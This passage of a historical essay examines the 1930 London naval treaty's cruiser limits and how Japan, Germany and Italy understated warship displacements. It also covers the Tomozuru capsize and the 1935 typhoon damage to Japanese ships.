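Ordinary bargaining did more to narrow the gap. Ramsay MacDonald, who became British prime minister in June 1929, first asked for 60 cruisers and then, in August, for 50: 15 with 8-inch guns and 35 with 6-inch guns. The August figure was 20 fewer than Britain had demanded at Geneva. The 50 ships came to 339,000 tons, and the General Board asked for the same tonnage, made up of 21 heavy cruisers, the ten existing *Omahas* and eight new 6-inch ships.

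Hoover wanted a lower American figure and summoned the Board to the White House on 11 September. Pressed to apply a yardstick, the admirals reluctantly estimated that allowing for age would reduce the eight new ships to five, and allowing for guns as well would reduce them to four, but they refused to accept this as a measure of parity. After a second meeting they settled for five ships, which brought the American total to 315,000 tons.

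Stimson's weights, in the version that favours large ships, would have made these two fleets nearly equal. Every American cruiser in the plan was over 5,000 tons, so the American total becomes 315,000 ÷ 0.9, or 350,000 tons. Britain's fifteen heavy cruisers, at 146,800 tons, become about 163,100. If all its other cruisers were under 5,000 tons, their 192,200 tons would count unchanged, for a British total of about 355,300. Some were larger, so the real British total would have been higher.

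The yardstick never became a treaty rule, because the American navy would not endorse any version and the British never saw a complete one. The politicians also turned out not to need it. Gibson had told the British in June that each side could state its minimum and the yardstick "could be made to fit" the result. Hall reasonably calls it a public relations exercise. Making it more than that would have been hard, because a cruiser's value depends on its task. A large cruiser would probably beat a small one in a gun battle, but it cannot patrol two trade routes at once, as two small cruisers can.

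### The London terms

All five powers met in London in January 1930 and signed a treaty on 22 April. The text on NavWeaps sets these totals for the end of 1936:

| | United States | British Commonwealth | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers, number | 18 | 15 | 12 |
| Heavy cruisers, tons | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 |
| Light cruisers, tons | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 |
| Destroyers, tons | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 |
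| Submarines, tons | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 |

The treaty classed a cruiser as heavy if it had any gun larger than 6.1 inches and as light if it did not. The 6.1-inch limit matched the guns on France's light cruisers. Britain had wanted lower displacement limits at Geneva, but the treaty did not separate the two types by size, so a light cruiser could still displace 10,000 tons.

MacDonald had pressed the Americans to accept eighteen heavy cruisers because of Japan. If the United States built all 23 and Japan got 70 per cent of that number, Japan would have sixteen, one more than Britain. The Americans conceded little, since the five ships they gave up existed only in blueprints, as the Poverty Bay Herald (1930) pointed out.

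The treaty allowed Japan 60 per cent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, but the United States agreed to complete its last three no earlier than 1936, 1937 and 1938 respectively. When the treaty expired at the end of 1936, the Americans could therefore have at most sixteen, and Japan would have about 68 per cent of their tonnage. Japan also got 70 per cent in light cruisers and destroyers and parity in submarines, but many of its naval officers were still furious.

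Article 18 kept a trace of the yardstick. For each of its last three heavy cruisers, the United States could choose to build 15,166 tons of light cruisers instead, which made a ton of heavy cruiser worth about one and a half tons of light. The figure evidently came from the tonnage totals and not from any study of fighting power, since making all three exchanges would bring the American cruiser total to 338,998 tons, two tons short of the British total.

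The treaty closed several loopholes that navies had used in the 1920s. Carriers of every size now counted toward the carrier totals. Destroyers could not exceed 1,850 tons or carry guns above 5.1 inches, and only 16 per cent of a navy's destroyer tonnage could go into ships of more than 1,500 tons. New submarines were limited to 2,000 tons, with an allowance for three larger ones, and France could keep the *Surcouf*. Governments had to report the displacement, dimensions and largest gun of each new cruiser, destroyer and submarine within a month of starting it and again within a month of completing it.

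The London treaty also allowed up to a quarter of a navy's cruiser tonnage to have decks for landing aircraft without counting as carriers. American designers sketched such ships but never built one. The treaty exempted surface warships of 600 tons or less from all limits. It also exempted surface warships of up to 2,000 tons if they had no torpedoes, were no faster than 20 knots and had at most four guns above 3 inches, none of them above 6.1 inches.

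Japan, Italy and France all designed torpedo boats of about 600 tons. Japan used them to get small destroyers that did not count toward its destroyer total. Italy and France had no such total, so the exemption can hardly have been their main reason, unless they expected to accept limits later.

France and Italy signed the treaty but stayed out of the part that set the totals because they could not agree on parity with each other. This worried Britain, which had to consider both fleets. Article 21 therefore contained an escalator clause. If building by a country outside the totals threatened the security of one of the three powers bound by them, that power could exceed its own limit after telling the other two by how much and why. The others could then make a proportionate increase.

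### Large ships with small guns

The United States had 143,500 tons for light cruisers, and the *Omahas* used 70,500 of them. The remaining 73,000 tons would have been enough for ten ships of about 7,000 tons. The navy instead chose seven ships of nearly 10,000 tons, the *Brooklyn* class, and began building them in 1934 and 1935. Two near-sisters followed in 1936.

Many American admirals had opposed the treaty because they wanted 8-inch guns in all their new cruisers. A U.S. Senate committee heard 25 witnesses on the subject, and their testimony filled about 1,500 pages. Because the treaty allowed the United States no more heavy cruisers, American designers put as many 6-inch guns as they could on a heavy cruiser's hull. Japan had already begun the *Mogami* class, with fifteen 6.1-inch guns, and the resulting American ships, the *Brooklyn* class, carried the same number.

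| | *New Orleans* | *Brooklyn* | *Southampton* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty type | heavy | light | light |
| Navy | United States | United States | Britain |
| First of class begun | 1930 | 1934 | 1934 |
| Standard tons | about 10,000 | about 9,800 | about 9,100 |
| Main guns | nine 8-inch | fifteen 6-inch | twelve 6-inch |
| Side belt | 5 inches | 5 inches | 4.5 inches |

A *Brooklyn*'s fifteen 6-inch guns fired a lighter salvo than a *New Orleans*'s nine 8-inch guns, about 1,950 pounds against 2,340. But each 6-inch gun fired eight rounds a minute and each 8-inch gun four, so the light cruiser could fire 15,600 pounds of shells a minute and the heavy cruiser 9,360. The 8-inch gun was still better at long range, but at night or in poor visibility the *Brooklyn* might well have the advantage.

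Britain had hoped that every navy would build small cruisers. Under the new totals it began the *Leander* class, of about 7,000 tons with eight 6-inch guns, and then the *Arethusa* class, of only 5,200 tons with six. The *Mogamis* upset this plan, because the Admiralty did not want its light cruisers to meet ships with twice as many guns. In 1934 it began the Town class, starting with the *Southampton* and the *Newcastle*. Ten were built, the last two larger than the rest.

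Building the larger ships meant Britain could have fewer new cruisers. The treaty let it complete 91,000 tons of them by the end of 1936, enough for fourteen ships of 6,500 tons but only ten the size of the *Southampton*. Britain and the United States had disagreed at Geneva over the same choice between size and numbers, and Britain now had to make it within its own fleet.

The limit on heavy cruisers therefore left another loophole, since much the same ship could count as heavy or light depending on its guns. The clearest evidence is the *Wichita*, the eighteenth American heavy cruiser, which the navy built on a modified *Brooklyn* light-cruiser hull with nine 8-inch guns. The negotiators could have prevented this by limiting the size of light cruisers, as Britain had proposed in 1927, but the Americans had never wanted small cruisers. The 6-inch guns were not only a way around the rules,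 however, as the US Navy built more 6-inch cruisers than 8-inch ones during the Second World War, when no treaty was in force.

The gap was narrower than the one left in 1922, however, because the 1930 treaty limited the total tonnage of each navy's light cruisers, so a navy that made each ship larger could have fewer of them.

### What London held back

By the end of 1930 Britain and Japan had begun as many 8-inch cruisers as the treaty allowed them, and Britain never built another. Japan's navy had drawn up plans for four more, perhaps only to strengthen its position before the conference. The United States stopped at 18 instead of 23. The *Hawkins* class, whose size had set the 1922 ceiling, now counted as heavy because of its 7.5-inch guns. These ships put Britain over its allowance of 15, and the treaty provided for two of them to be disposed of in 1936.

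The cuts were larger for other types of ship. Japan had to reduce its submarine tonnage by about a third. Britain gave up five battleships and battlecruisers, the United States three and Japan one, although each could keep one of these, partly disarmed, for training. This reduced the three fleets to fifteen, fifteen and nine capital ships several years earlier than the Washington timetable required.

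It is hard to say how much building the treaty prevented, because the Depression was also forcing governments to economise. The Japanese government was committed to cutting spending before the conference met, and would probably not have paid for its navy's whole programme even without the treaty. MacDonald's reduction from seventy cruisers to fifty also came before the treaty. But the treaty made fifty much safer for Britain by limiting what the United States and Japan could build in reply.

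## Japanese cruisers: overweight ships and failures at sea

The London treaty of 1930 allowed Japan 108,400 tons of heavy cruisers, exactly the declared tonnage of the twelve ships Japan had built or begun (four of 7,100 tons and eight of 10,000). All twelve turned out heavier than declared, with a real total of about 122,000 tons. This was 68 per cent of the American allowance instead of 60, and close to the 70 per cent that Japanese officers had wanted since 1907.

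| Class | First begun | Declared tons | Designed tons | Tons as built | Main guns | 24-inch torpedo tubes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Furutaka* (2 ships) | 1922 | 7,100 | 7,100 | about 7,950 | six 8-inch | 12 |
| *Myoko* (4) | 1924 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 11,250–11,600 | ten 8-inch | 12 |
| *Takao* (4) | 1927 | 10,000 | about 10,000 | about 11,350 | ten 8-inch | 8 |
| *Mogami* (4) | 1931 | 8,500 | 9,500 | about 11,000 | fifteen 6.1-inch, later ten 8-inch | 12 |

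The tonnages are standard displacement. The 122,000-ton total leaves out the *Mogamis*, which counted as light cruisers, and counts two *Aoba*-class ships at the *Furutaka*'s weight. The *Aobas* had the same six guns, but in twin turrets instead of single ones.

### More weapons on each ship

Japan could not afford to outbuild the United States in cruisers. The Naval General Staff, which drew up the requirements for new ships, therefore wanted each Japanese cruiser to be stronger than its American counterpart. It planned to wear down an approaching American fleet with torpedo attacks, many of them at night, before the battleships met.

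The task of designing such ships first fell to Hiraga Yuzuru, the navy's leading naval architect. In 1922 the navy began building his experimental light cruiser *Yubari*, which was to match the speed, range and broadside of earlier Japanese light cruisers on 57 per cent of their displacement. He applied the same methods to the *Furutaka*, which impressed foreign observers. In April 1926 the naval correspondent of London's Daily News, quoted in the Evening Post's *Naval Surprise*, called the *Furutaka* and its sisters better value than the 10,000-ton cruisers Britain was building. But he relied on the declared displacement of 7,100 tons, or about 1,180 tons for each 8-inch gun. At the ship's real weight, the figure was 1,325 tons per gun, more than the 1,225 or so in a British *Kent*.

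The *Myoko* class was much more ambitious. It had as many 8-inch guns as the American *Pensacola*, was three knots faster, and carried about twice the weight of armour. By a rough estimate, all this could not fit within the 10,000-ton limit. The *Pensacola* displaced 9,100 tons. Matching the *Myoko*'s 130,000 horsepower would add about 460 tons of machinery, at 45 pounds per horsepower, and matching its armour would add another 1,100, for a total of 10,660 tons before counting the torpedoes. Hiraga saved weight by making the armour part of the hull's structure, but evidently not enough to meet the limit.

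The torpedoes became much more dangerous in 1935, when the navy introduced the Type 93, which ran on pure oxygen instead of compressed air. According to Pyke's *Blinded by the Rising Sun* (2016), a study of American intelligence on Japan, it carried nearly 500 kilograms of explosive, had a top speed of 48 knots and could travel up to 40 kilometres at lower speeds. It left almost no visible wake. A cruiser that carried it could threaten a battleship from a safe distance, which no 8-inch gun could do.

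### Hiraga, Fujimoto and the staff

For the *Myoko* class, the staff first asked for eight guns, eight torpedo tubes and a range of 10,000 nautical miles. Hiraga persuaded the staff to accept ten guns, a range of 8,000 miles and no torpedoes. The tubes would have been inside the hull above the engine rooms, and he thought torpedoes there would be as dangerous to the ship as to the enemy. The navy approved this design in August 1923 at exactly 10,000 tons.

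Hiraga then spent November 1923 to August 1924 abroad, according to the War Thunder Wiki, a reference site for players of a combat game. While he was away, the navy's torpedo specialists convinced the staff to put the torpedoes back. Fujimoto Kikuo, who had taken over the design, added eight tubes, and the number later rose to twelve. The staff also wanted six anti-aircraft guns instead of four.

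Both sides of the dispute could cite the war as evidence. In the Java Sea in February 1942, torpedoes from the *Myoko*-class cruisers *Nachi* and *Haguro* sank two Dutch cruisers and a destroyer, after long-range gunfire had achieved little. But at Midway in June, American bombs started fires on the *Mogami*-class cruiser *Mikuma*, and its own torpedoes exploded.

Fujimoto then designed the *Takao* class, which had a much larger bridge and main guns that could point almost high enough to fire at aircraft overhead. He moved the torpedo tubes from inside the hull to the deck above, which partly answered Hiraga's objection but put more weight high in the ship. Pyke reports that an American naval attaché who travelled on one of these cruisers in 1936 was struck by its extraordinarily large superstructure.

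### Mistakes, additions and false figures

The *Yubari* is the clearest evidence that Japanese designers underestimated weights. It came out 419 tons too heavy, an error of nearly 14 per cent. No treaty limit applied to a cruiser of that size, so the navy had no reason to plan for one weight and build to another. The *Furutaka* was about 850 tons, or 12 per cent, too heavy, but still more than 2,000 tons under the limit.

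For the *Myoko* class, it is possible to separate the mistakes from the additions. Weapons and Warfare gives the ships' weights in metric tons at trial displacement, a measure that includes two-thirds of the fuel. The figures for the *Nachi*, the first of the class to be finished, are:

| | Metric tons |
|---|---|
| Design approved in 1923 | 11,850 |
| Staff's estimate for its additions | 500 |
| Remaining excess | 988 |
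| Finished ship | 13,338 |

About a third of the excess therefore came from changes the staff had ordered. Most of the rest was probably error, although small unrecorded changes may account for some of it. American designers erred by about as much in the other direction, because they allowed a generous margin for uncertainty while the Japanese allowed hardly any.

The extra weight also harmed the ships, which is good reason to think that much of it was unintended. The *Myokos*' range fell to about 7,000 miles. They floated so deep that only 6 feet of the armour belt showed above water amidships, and only 1 foot at its ends. Weapons and Warfare puts the increase in draught at almost 4 feet, but this looks too high, since an extra 1,500 tons should lower a hull of that size by only about 2 feet.

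The staff knowingly exceeded the limit, however. The approved design had no tonnage to spare, and the staff calculated that its additions would weigh 500 tons. Japan continued to declare 10,000 tons. The navy also ran the ships' speed trials at 12,350 metric tons, the displacement it had planned after the additions, instead of the 13,300 or so that they displaced with two-thirds of their fuel. To do this, it must have known that the ships were too heavy.

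Hiraga's surviving papers help to date that knowledge. The table *一万噸級計画完成重量比較表 4.12.20*, in the Yuzuru Hiraga Digital Archive, compares the planned and completed weights of the 10,000-ton class. The date in its title, which uses the Japanese calendar, is 20 December 1929, a month before the London conference opened. Someone in the navy had therefore set out the real weights before Japan signed a treaty that counted these ships at 10,000 tons each, though the diplomats who signed it may not have known them.

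### Why high weight capsizes a ship

Excess weight is most dangerous when it is high in the ship. A ship's weight pulls it down through its centre of gravity, and the water pushes it up through the centre of the submerged part of the hull. In an upright ship, these forces are in line. When the ship leans to the right, more of its right side goes under water, so the upward push moves to the right.

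A vertical line through the new position of that push crosses the middle line of the ship at a point called the metacentre. If the metacentre is above the centre of gravity, the two forces turn the ship upright again. If it is below, they push the ship further over. The distance from the centre of gravity up to the metacentre is the metacentric height, and for small angles it determines how strongly the ship rights itself:

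righting force (as a turning moment) = displacement × metacentric height × sine of the angle

A new gun on a high deck raises the centre of gravity, so it reduces the metacentric height. The rise is easy to calculate:

rise = added weight × its height above the old centre of gravity ÷ new displacement

Adding 30 tons at a point 20 feet above a ship's centre of gravity raises that centre by less than an inch on a 10,000-ton cruiser, but by about a foot on a 600-ton boat.

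Designers can restore stability by putting ballast low in the hull or by widening the hull with bulges, which raise the metacentre. Fuel low in the hull also adds stability, so a ship becomes less stable as it burns its oil. But too much metacentric height makes a ship roll violently, as happened with the first American treaty cruisers.

The formula holds only for small angles. As a ship leans further, the edge of its deck goes under water and the righting force stops growing, then falls. Beyond a certain angle the force disappears and the ship turns over.

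### The *Tomozuru*

The *Tomozuru* was one of the 600-ton torpedo boats that Japan built to serve as small destroyers without counting towards its treaty total. Each carried three 5-inch guns and four torpedo tubes and could reach 30 knots. By Navypedia's calculation, the armament took up 22.7 per cent of the displacement.

In September 1933 a British newspaper's naval expert accused Japan of secretly building beyond the London limits. The report, Papers Past's *Secret Navy*, mentioned new 600-ton "sea wolves" and submarines assembled from stored parts. The 600-ton boats were lawful, but the Japanese navy had already found a fault in their design.

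*Capsize of torpedo boat Tomozuru*, in Japan's Failure Knowledge Database, describes the warnings before the accident. After the first boat, the *Chidori*, was launched in April 1933, the shipyard found that it was 30 tons too heavy and that its centre of gravity was 30 centimetres (about a foot) too high. The extra 30 tons could have caused all of that rise only if they were more than 18 feet above the planned centre of gravity, roughly level with the bridge, so the designers had probably also misjudged the height of other weights.

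The yard reported the problem to headquarters, which decided to deal with it after the trials. That autumn the *Chidori* leaned more than 30 degrees in a moderate turn at 28 knots, and the crew abandoned the sharper turns as too dangerous. The navy fitted bulges to the sides. The boat then leaned only 20 degrees in a much sharper turn, and the navy accepted it for service.

The *Tomozuru* joined the fleet with the same changes on 24 February 1934. On 12 March, it was returning to the port of Sasebo from a night exercise that the flagship had called off because of the weather. Waves were hitting the boat from diagonally behind, at close to the rate at which it naturally rolled, and it capsized shortly after four in the morning.

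Aircraft and ships found the hull floating upside down that afternoon, and the cruiser *Tatsuta* towed it to Sasebo. Two days after the accident, *Three Survivors* (1934), in New Zealand's Evening Post, reported that rescuers had heard hammering from inside and passed milk through a hole in the hull. One hundred of the 113 men aboard died.

An inquiry under Admiral Nomura Kichisaburo reported on 2 April that the boat had lacked stability. It had little fuel or water low in the hull but a full load of torpedoes above, so it was less stable than the *Chidori* had been on its trials. It would have lost its righting force before it leaned 50 degrees, and Pyke writes that it was rolling 40 to 45 degrees before it capsized. Umeda, Osugi and colleagues (2019), in *Pure loss of stability in stern quartering waves*, used the accident as a test case for computer simulations. They study accidents in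 which a wave crest overtaking a ship lifts the middle of the hull and leaves the ends with less support, so the ship briefly loses much of its stability.

The Failure Knowledge Database blames both the officers who demanded so many weapons and the designers who agreed to them. The navy removed Fujimoto from his post as head of warship design, and he died in January 1935. It rebuilt the *Tomozuru* with smaller guns, half the torpedo tubes and more weight low down. These changes increased the boat's displacement from 535 tons to 600, exactly the treaty's exemption limit, and cut its speed to 28 knots. Over the next two years the navy also reduced the superstructures of other ships and redesigned the ships it was building.

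### The typhoon of September 1935

Many Japanese ships had weak hulls as well as being top-heavy, and making a ship more stable does not strengthen its hull. On 26 September 1935 the Fourth Fleet, which the navy had assembled for manoeuvres, ran into a typhoon about 250 miles east of northern Japan, and fifty-four men died. Waves broke the bows off two *Fubuki*-type destroyers, the *Hatsuyuki* and *Yugiri*. They also damaged the carrier *Ryujo* and loosened rivets in the middle of the *Myoko*.

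Kobayashi, in *The 4th Fleet incident*, explains what went wrong with the destroyers. When a ship lies between two wave crests, they hold up its ends while the middle sags, which squeezes the deck and stretches the bottom. Designers calculated the strain by assuming a wave as long as the ship, with a height one-twentieth of its length. The waves in the typhoon were twice as steep, with heights about one-tenth of their length.

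Waves that steep increased the stress on a *Fubuki*-type destroyer by 45 per cent amidships and 69 per cent near the bow. Designers normally gave the ends of a hull ample reserve strength, but on these ships they had used thinner supports there to save weight. The ships were also heavier than planned. As they pitched, the steel of the foredeck wrinkled, the wrinkles became cracks, and the bows broke off.

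Two months earlier, the same kind of wrinkles had appeared on the destroyer *Murakumo* after a fast run in heavy seas. A major who investigated concluded that the ship was seriously weak and advised the navy to reconsider sending others of its type on the manoeuvres. His superior rejected the advice because he feared a scandal, and the navy strengthened only the *Murakumo*.

Nomura also led the first inquiry into the typhoon damage, and a larger committee under Admiral Kobayashi Seizo reported in April 1936. The committee recognised that such steep waves were fairly common near Japan. It estimated that winds of 40 metres a second, which raised waves 11 to 14 metres high, occurred about ten times a year. Designers now had to calculate for waves a tenth as high as they were long. The committee also found that welding had often weakened the joints that mattered most to a hull's strength, so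 shipyards went back to riveting them.

The navy then stripped the plating from most of its smaller ships and rebuilt them with stronger hulls. Each *Fubuki*-type destroyer went from a declared 1,750 tons to about 2,050 and lost about 4 knots. The new weight exceeded the London treaty's 1,850-ton limit for destroyers, but the treaty was about to expire. Hiraga, by then a professor at the University of Tokyo, helped direct the work. The yards had done most of it by the end of 1936 and finished in 1938.

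Kobayashi blames the naval treaties for the weak hulls, arguing that they led the navy to put too many weapons on each ship. This is convincing for the *Tomozuru*, whose size came directly from a treaty exemption. It is less convincing for the *Fubukis*, which Japan designed before any treaty effectively limited destroyers. The naval staff's wish to offset the 1922 battleship ratio probably mattered more.

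### The *Mogami* and its two sets of guns

The *Mogami* class combined most of these problems. Because Japan had used up its heavy cruiser allowance, the staff asked for four light cruisers of 8,500 tons that could do almost everything a 10,000-ton heavy cruiser could. They were to have fifteen 6.1-inch guns, twelve torpedo tubes and a speed of 37 knots. The American *Brooklyn* class had as many guns but no torpedoes and was slower, yet still displaced about 9,800 tons.

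The 8,500-ton figure was false from the start, because Fujimoto's design already came to 9,500 tons. Japan had a strong reason to declare the lower number. The six new ships it planned would use 51,000 tons of its 100,450-ton light cruiser allowance at 8,500 tons each, but 66,000 tons at 11,000 each. The treaty also required Japan to report each ship's displacement, so the false figure was a breach even before the finished ships exceeded 10,000 tons.

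The weight of the finished ships is less certain. Pyke gives 11,169 tons at "normal" displacement and treats this as proof that the *Mogami* broke the treaty limit. But normal displacement includes some of the fuel. If the *Mogami* carried as much as the *Myoko* design did at trial displacement, its standard displacement would have been about 9,500 tons. That matches the design, so Pyke's figure may be for the planned ship rather than the finished one. The usual estimate for the finished ships is about 11,000 tons standard.

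The *Mogami*'s builders welded it throughout to save weight, but many of the welds failed during its trials in March 1935. The hull twisted, fuel tanks burst, and two turrets could no longer turn properly. The typhoon in September made the damage worse and shook the bow so hard that it terrified the crew. The navy replaced nearly all the welded joints with riveted ones and widened the hull with bulges. After rebuilding, each ship in the class displaced almost 13,000 tons.

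In 1939 and 1940, after the treaties had lapsed, the navy replaced the five triple 6.1-inch turrets on each ship with twin 8-inch turrets. It reused some of the old turrets on the battleship *Yamato*. Pyke, following Eric Lacroix and Linton Wells's standard history of Japanese cruisers, finds that the staff had planned the exchange from the beginning. The staff had secretly required that the ships be able to change guns quickly if Japan left the treaty system. Japan also completed the fifth and sixth ships of the programme, the *Tone* and *Chikuma*, with 8-inch guns, although it had announced them as light cruisers.

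Japan's plan to rearm the *Mogamis* with heavier turrets got around the treaty without breaking it, since the ships carried lawful 6.1-inch guns for as long as the treaty lasted. But the heavier turrets would have been harder to fit on a ship that displaced only the declared 8,500 tons, so the plan depended partly on the false tonnage.

American officials were slow to believe that the class had been rearmed with 8-inch guns. In April 1940 the naval attaché in Tokyo reported that each ship now had ten of them and that the class had been designed to take them. Two of the ships had been seen with the new guns. The Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the navy's weapons, dismissed the report because it thought the design could not bear the turrets' weight. Reports of failed welds had persuaded many Americans that the ships were barely seaworthy. That year, contributors to the U.S. Naval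 Institute's journal were discussing whether Japan had removed turrets to make them safer. In 1941 William Puleston, a former head of American naval intelligence, still described the class as having 6-inch guns and displacing 8,500 tons.

Photographs of the *Mikuma* burning at Midway settled which guns the class carried. In October 1942 the Division of Naval Intelligence's *Mogami Class* (1942), an identification sheet for American forces, listed ten 8-inch guns. It put the displacement at 8,500 tons "official" and 14,000 "estimated", but still gave an average draught of only 14 feet 9 inches, which fitted the false official figure. With that draught and the sheet's length and beam, a ship of 8,500 tons would fill 54 per cent of a box around its underwater hull, which is normal for a cruiser, while a ship of 14,000 tons would fill 88 per cent, which is impossible for a fast warship. The real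 draught was at least 18 feet.

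## German and Italian false declarations and what others could detect

In the 1930s Germany and Italy also built battleships and heavy cruisers that were 13 to 40 per cent heavier than they declared to other governments. British officials could observe these ships more closely than Japan's, and in 1936 they had one in a British dry dock. Some officials suspected or knew that the declared weights were false, but the British government made no formal protest.

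### The 1935 and 1937 agreements

Adolf Hitler, who became German chancellor in January 1933, wanted a larger navy than the Treaty of Versailles allowed, but he did not want to provoke Britain. In November 1934 his government proposed a fleet 35 per cent as large as the British one. Hitler's envoy, Joachim von Ribbentrop, opened the talks in London on 4 June 1935 by demanding that Britain accept this ratio before discussing anything else. The British foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, walked out, but the Cabinet accepted the next day because ministers feared that Germany would otherwise build an even larger fleet. The Admiralty preferred a lower ratio but thought this one tolerable, and estimated that Germany could not reach 35 per cent before 1942.

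The two governments exchanged notes on 18 June. The *Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs* (1935), available on NavWeaps, permanently limited the German fleet's total tonnage to 35 per cent of the British Commonwealth's. In principle, the ratio also applied to each type of ship separately. Germany claimed the right to as many tons of submarines as Britain, but promised to stay within 45 per cent of Britain's tonnage unless it first gave notice and discussed the matter. Any extra submarines had to come out of its allowance for other types.

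Applied to the British totals in the 1922 and 1930 treaties, these percentages gave Germany the following allowances:

| | British total, tons | German share, tons |
|---|---|---|
| Capital ships | 525,000 | 183,750 |
| Aircraft carriers | 135,000 | 47,250 |
| Heavy cruisers | 146,800 | 51,380 |
| Light cruisers | 192,200 | 67,270 |
| Destroyers | 150,000 | 52,500 |
| Submarines, at 45 per cent | 52,700 | 23,715 |

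Britain had not consulted France or Italy. The French government objected that Britain had no right to release Germany from the Treaty of Versailles.

The 1935 notes limited the size of the fleet but not the size of each ship. Britain and Germany added that limit in a second agreement on 17 July 1937, based on the London treaty signed by Britain, France and the United States the year before. Britain negotiated a similar agreement with the Soviet Union at the same time, because Germany would not sign without one, according to a report in Papers Past. Future capital ships could not exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, according to the Hokitika Guardian's *Two Naval Pacts* (1937). Carriers, cruisers and submarines had lower limits. The agreement came into force on 4 November (The Press' *Naval Agreement Ratified* (1937)).

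Each government also had to report its building programme in the first four months of every year, and give details of its large ships at least four months before starting them. According to the copy of the 1936 treaty at the National Library of New Zealand, these details included standard displacement, length, beam, mean draught, engine power, speed and guns. Governments had to send them again within a month of completing the ship. These requirements went considerably further than those of the 1922 treaty, but the other governments still had no right to inspect anything.

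### The German figures

On 18 February 1938 an officer in the German navy's high command wrote a memorandum comparing the real size of its battleships with the size it had reported to Britain. Allied investigators captured the memorandum, and American prosecutors read from it at the Nuremberg war crimes trial in November 1945. According to its opening sentence, in the transcript reproduced by PHDN (1945), both classes displaced 20 per cent more than reported. The figures below come from Harvard Law School Library's *Notes in German Navy records, on the size of German battleships* (1938), converted from metres to feet.

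| | Length and beam, feet | Declared tons | Real tons | Declared draught, feet | Real draught, feet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Scharnhorst*, *Gneisenau* | 741 × 98 | 26,000 | 31,300 | 24.6 | 28.1 |
| *Bismarck*, *Tirpitz* | 791 × 118 | 35,000 | 41,700 | 25.9 | 28.5 |
| "H" class (planned) | 833 × 135 | 43,000, 45,000 or 46,850 | 56,200 | 25.8, 26.7 or 27.6 | 31.5 |

Germany understated the weight and draught but gave the true length and beam. Germany's naval attaché in London, Captain Erwin Wassner, gave the Admiralty figures for the *Scharnhorst* and *Gneisenau* in November 1935. Warshipsresearch's *Characteristics of German battleships Scharnhorst and Gneisenau* (2025) quotes his figures from a German file, and the length and beam match those in the memorandum exactly.

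The *Scharnhorst*'s real weight was well below 35,000 tons, so Germany could have declared it without exceeding any limit on single ships. But the secrecy began earlier, when Versailles still limited such ships to 10,000 tons. The *Scharnhorst* and its sister ship began as an order for more pocket battleships like the *Deutschland*. In June 1934 Hitler told Admiral Erich Raeder, the head of the navy, to keep quiet about warships above the Versailles limit, according to the judgment passage in PHDN. Raeder already expected these two to reach 25,000 or 26,000 tons.

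The *Admiral Hipper* class of heavy cruisers exceeded its declared weight by even more. Germany announced five ships of 10,000 tons with eight 8-inch guns each, but the finished ships displaced about 14,000 tons. In May 1937 the Hokitika Guardian predicted that they would be better fighting ships than British 10,000-ton cruisers. British journalists had praised Japan's *Furutaka* in much the same way eleven years earlier, also relying on a false weight.

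### Raeder's defence

At Nuremberg, Raeder admitted that the battleships broke the 1937 agreement. His lawyer, Walter Siemers, argued that the breach was technical and did not show an intention to wage aggressive war. The excerpts in the Battleship Bismarck Website's *Grossadmiral Raeder Testimony at the Nuremberg Trials* (1946) contain several explanations for the breach.

Raeder testified that Germany expected to have very few battleships and wanted each to be as hard to sink as possible. Designers therefore divided the hulls into more compartments, and the extra steel made the ships heavier. The navy did not want the deeper draught that resulted, because the mouths of the Elbe, Weser and Jade are shallow. He also blamed inexperience, saying that German designers had not built heavy warships for a long time and that the high command had to send the shipyards additional orders during construction.

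Some of this is believable, since American and Japanese designers also misjudged weights, but extra compartments can explain only part of the 6,700-ton excess. Inch-thick steel plate weighs 41 pounds per square foot, so 6,700 tons would make 366,000 square feet of it, enough for about sixty 50-foot-high walls across the full width of the *Bismarck*. The ship had 22 main watertight sections, and many of its bulkheads were thinner than an inch.

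The planned "H" class is stronger evidence against Raeder. In February 1938, before any yard had begun one, the navy was already considering three false displacements for the 56,200-ton ship, each with a matching draught, so weight added during construction cannot explain the difference. The highest, 46,850 tons, was five-sixths of the real weight, almost the same proportion as for the *Scharnhorst* and *Bismarck*. A staff section advised against declaring more than Britain, the Soviet Union or Japan was likely to publish, "in order that we may not be held responsible for a race in armaments". When the British prosecutor, Sir David Maxwell-Fyfe, confronted Raeder with this passage, he replied that it concerned a future date. That may be true, but it also means the navy planned further false declarations.

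Even if the extra weight was accidental, Germany could have reported it. The 1937 agreement allowed either country to exceed the limits in some circumstances, provided it told the other. Raeder said the navy had reported only the original design figures. When Maxwell-Fyfe asked why it had not sent a correction, Raeder answered that he could no longer say.

Siemers also pointed out that the two governments had raised the limit to 45,000 tons on 30 June 1938, in UK Parliament's *Protocol modifying the Anglo-German Agreement of 17 July 1937* (1938). In his view this settled the matter of the *Bismarck*. But it weakens the defence, because Germany continued to declare 35,000 tons when it could have declared 41,700 without exceeding the new limit.

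Raeder was on firmer ground when he said that Germany had not exceeded its total battleship tonnage before the war. At their real weights, the ships came to:

34,000 (three pocket battleships) + 62,600 (two *Scharnhorsts*) + 83,400 (two *Bismarcks*) = 180,000 tons

This total was 3,750 tons below the allowance of 183,750. But at their declared weights, the same seven ships totalled only 152,000 tons, which seemed to leave Germany 31,750 tons for another ship. The false figures would have begun to matter for the total once Germany completed its next battleship, unless British building had raised the allowance by then.

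His argument does not work for the planned heavy cruisers. The allowance of 51,380 tons was enough for five ships of 10,000 tons, but only three of 14,000. All five would have totalled about 70,000 tons, 36 per cent over the allowance. Germany never reached that total because it finished only three before the war halted the programme.

### Italy and the *Gorizia*

Italy declared its four *Zara*-class cruisers at the treaty maximum of 10,000 tons, but they displaced between 11,330 and 11,710. Its first two *Littorio*-class battleships, begun in 1934 and declared at 35,000 tons, displaced about 40,600 tons each.

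The *Littorios* also broke a limit on total tonnage. At their declared weight, the two ships used exactly the 70,000 tons that Italy could build during the holiday under the treaty's replacement table, reproduced on ibiblio. Their real combined weight was about 81,000 tons.

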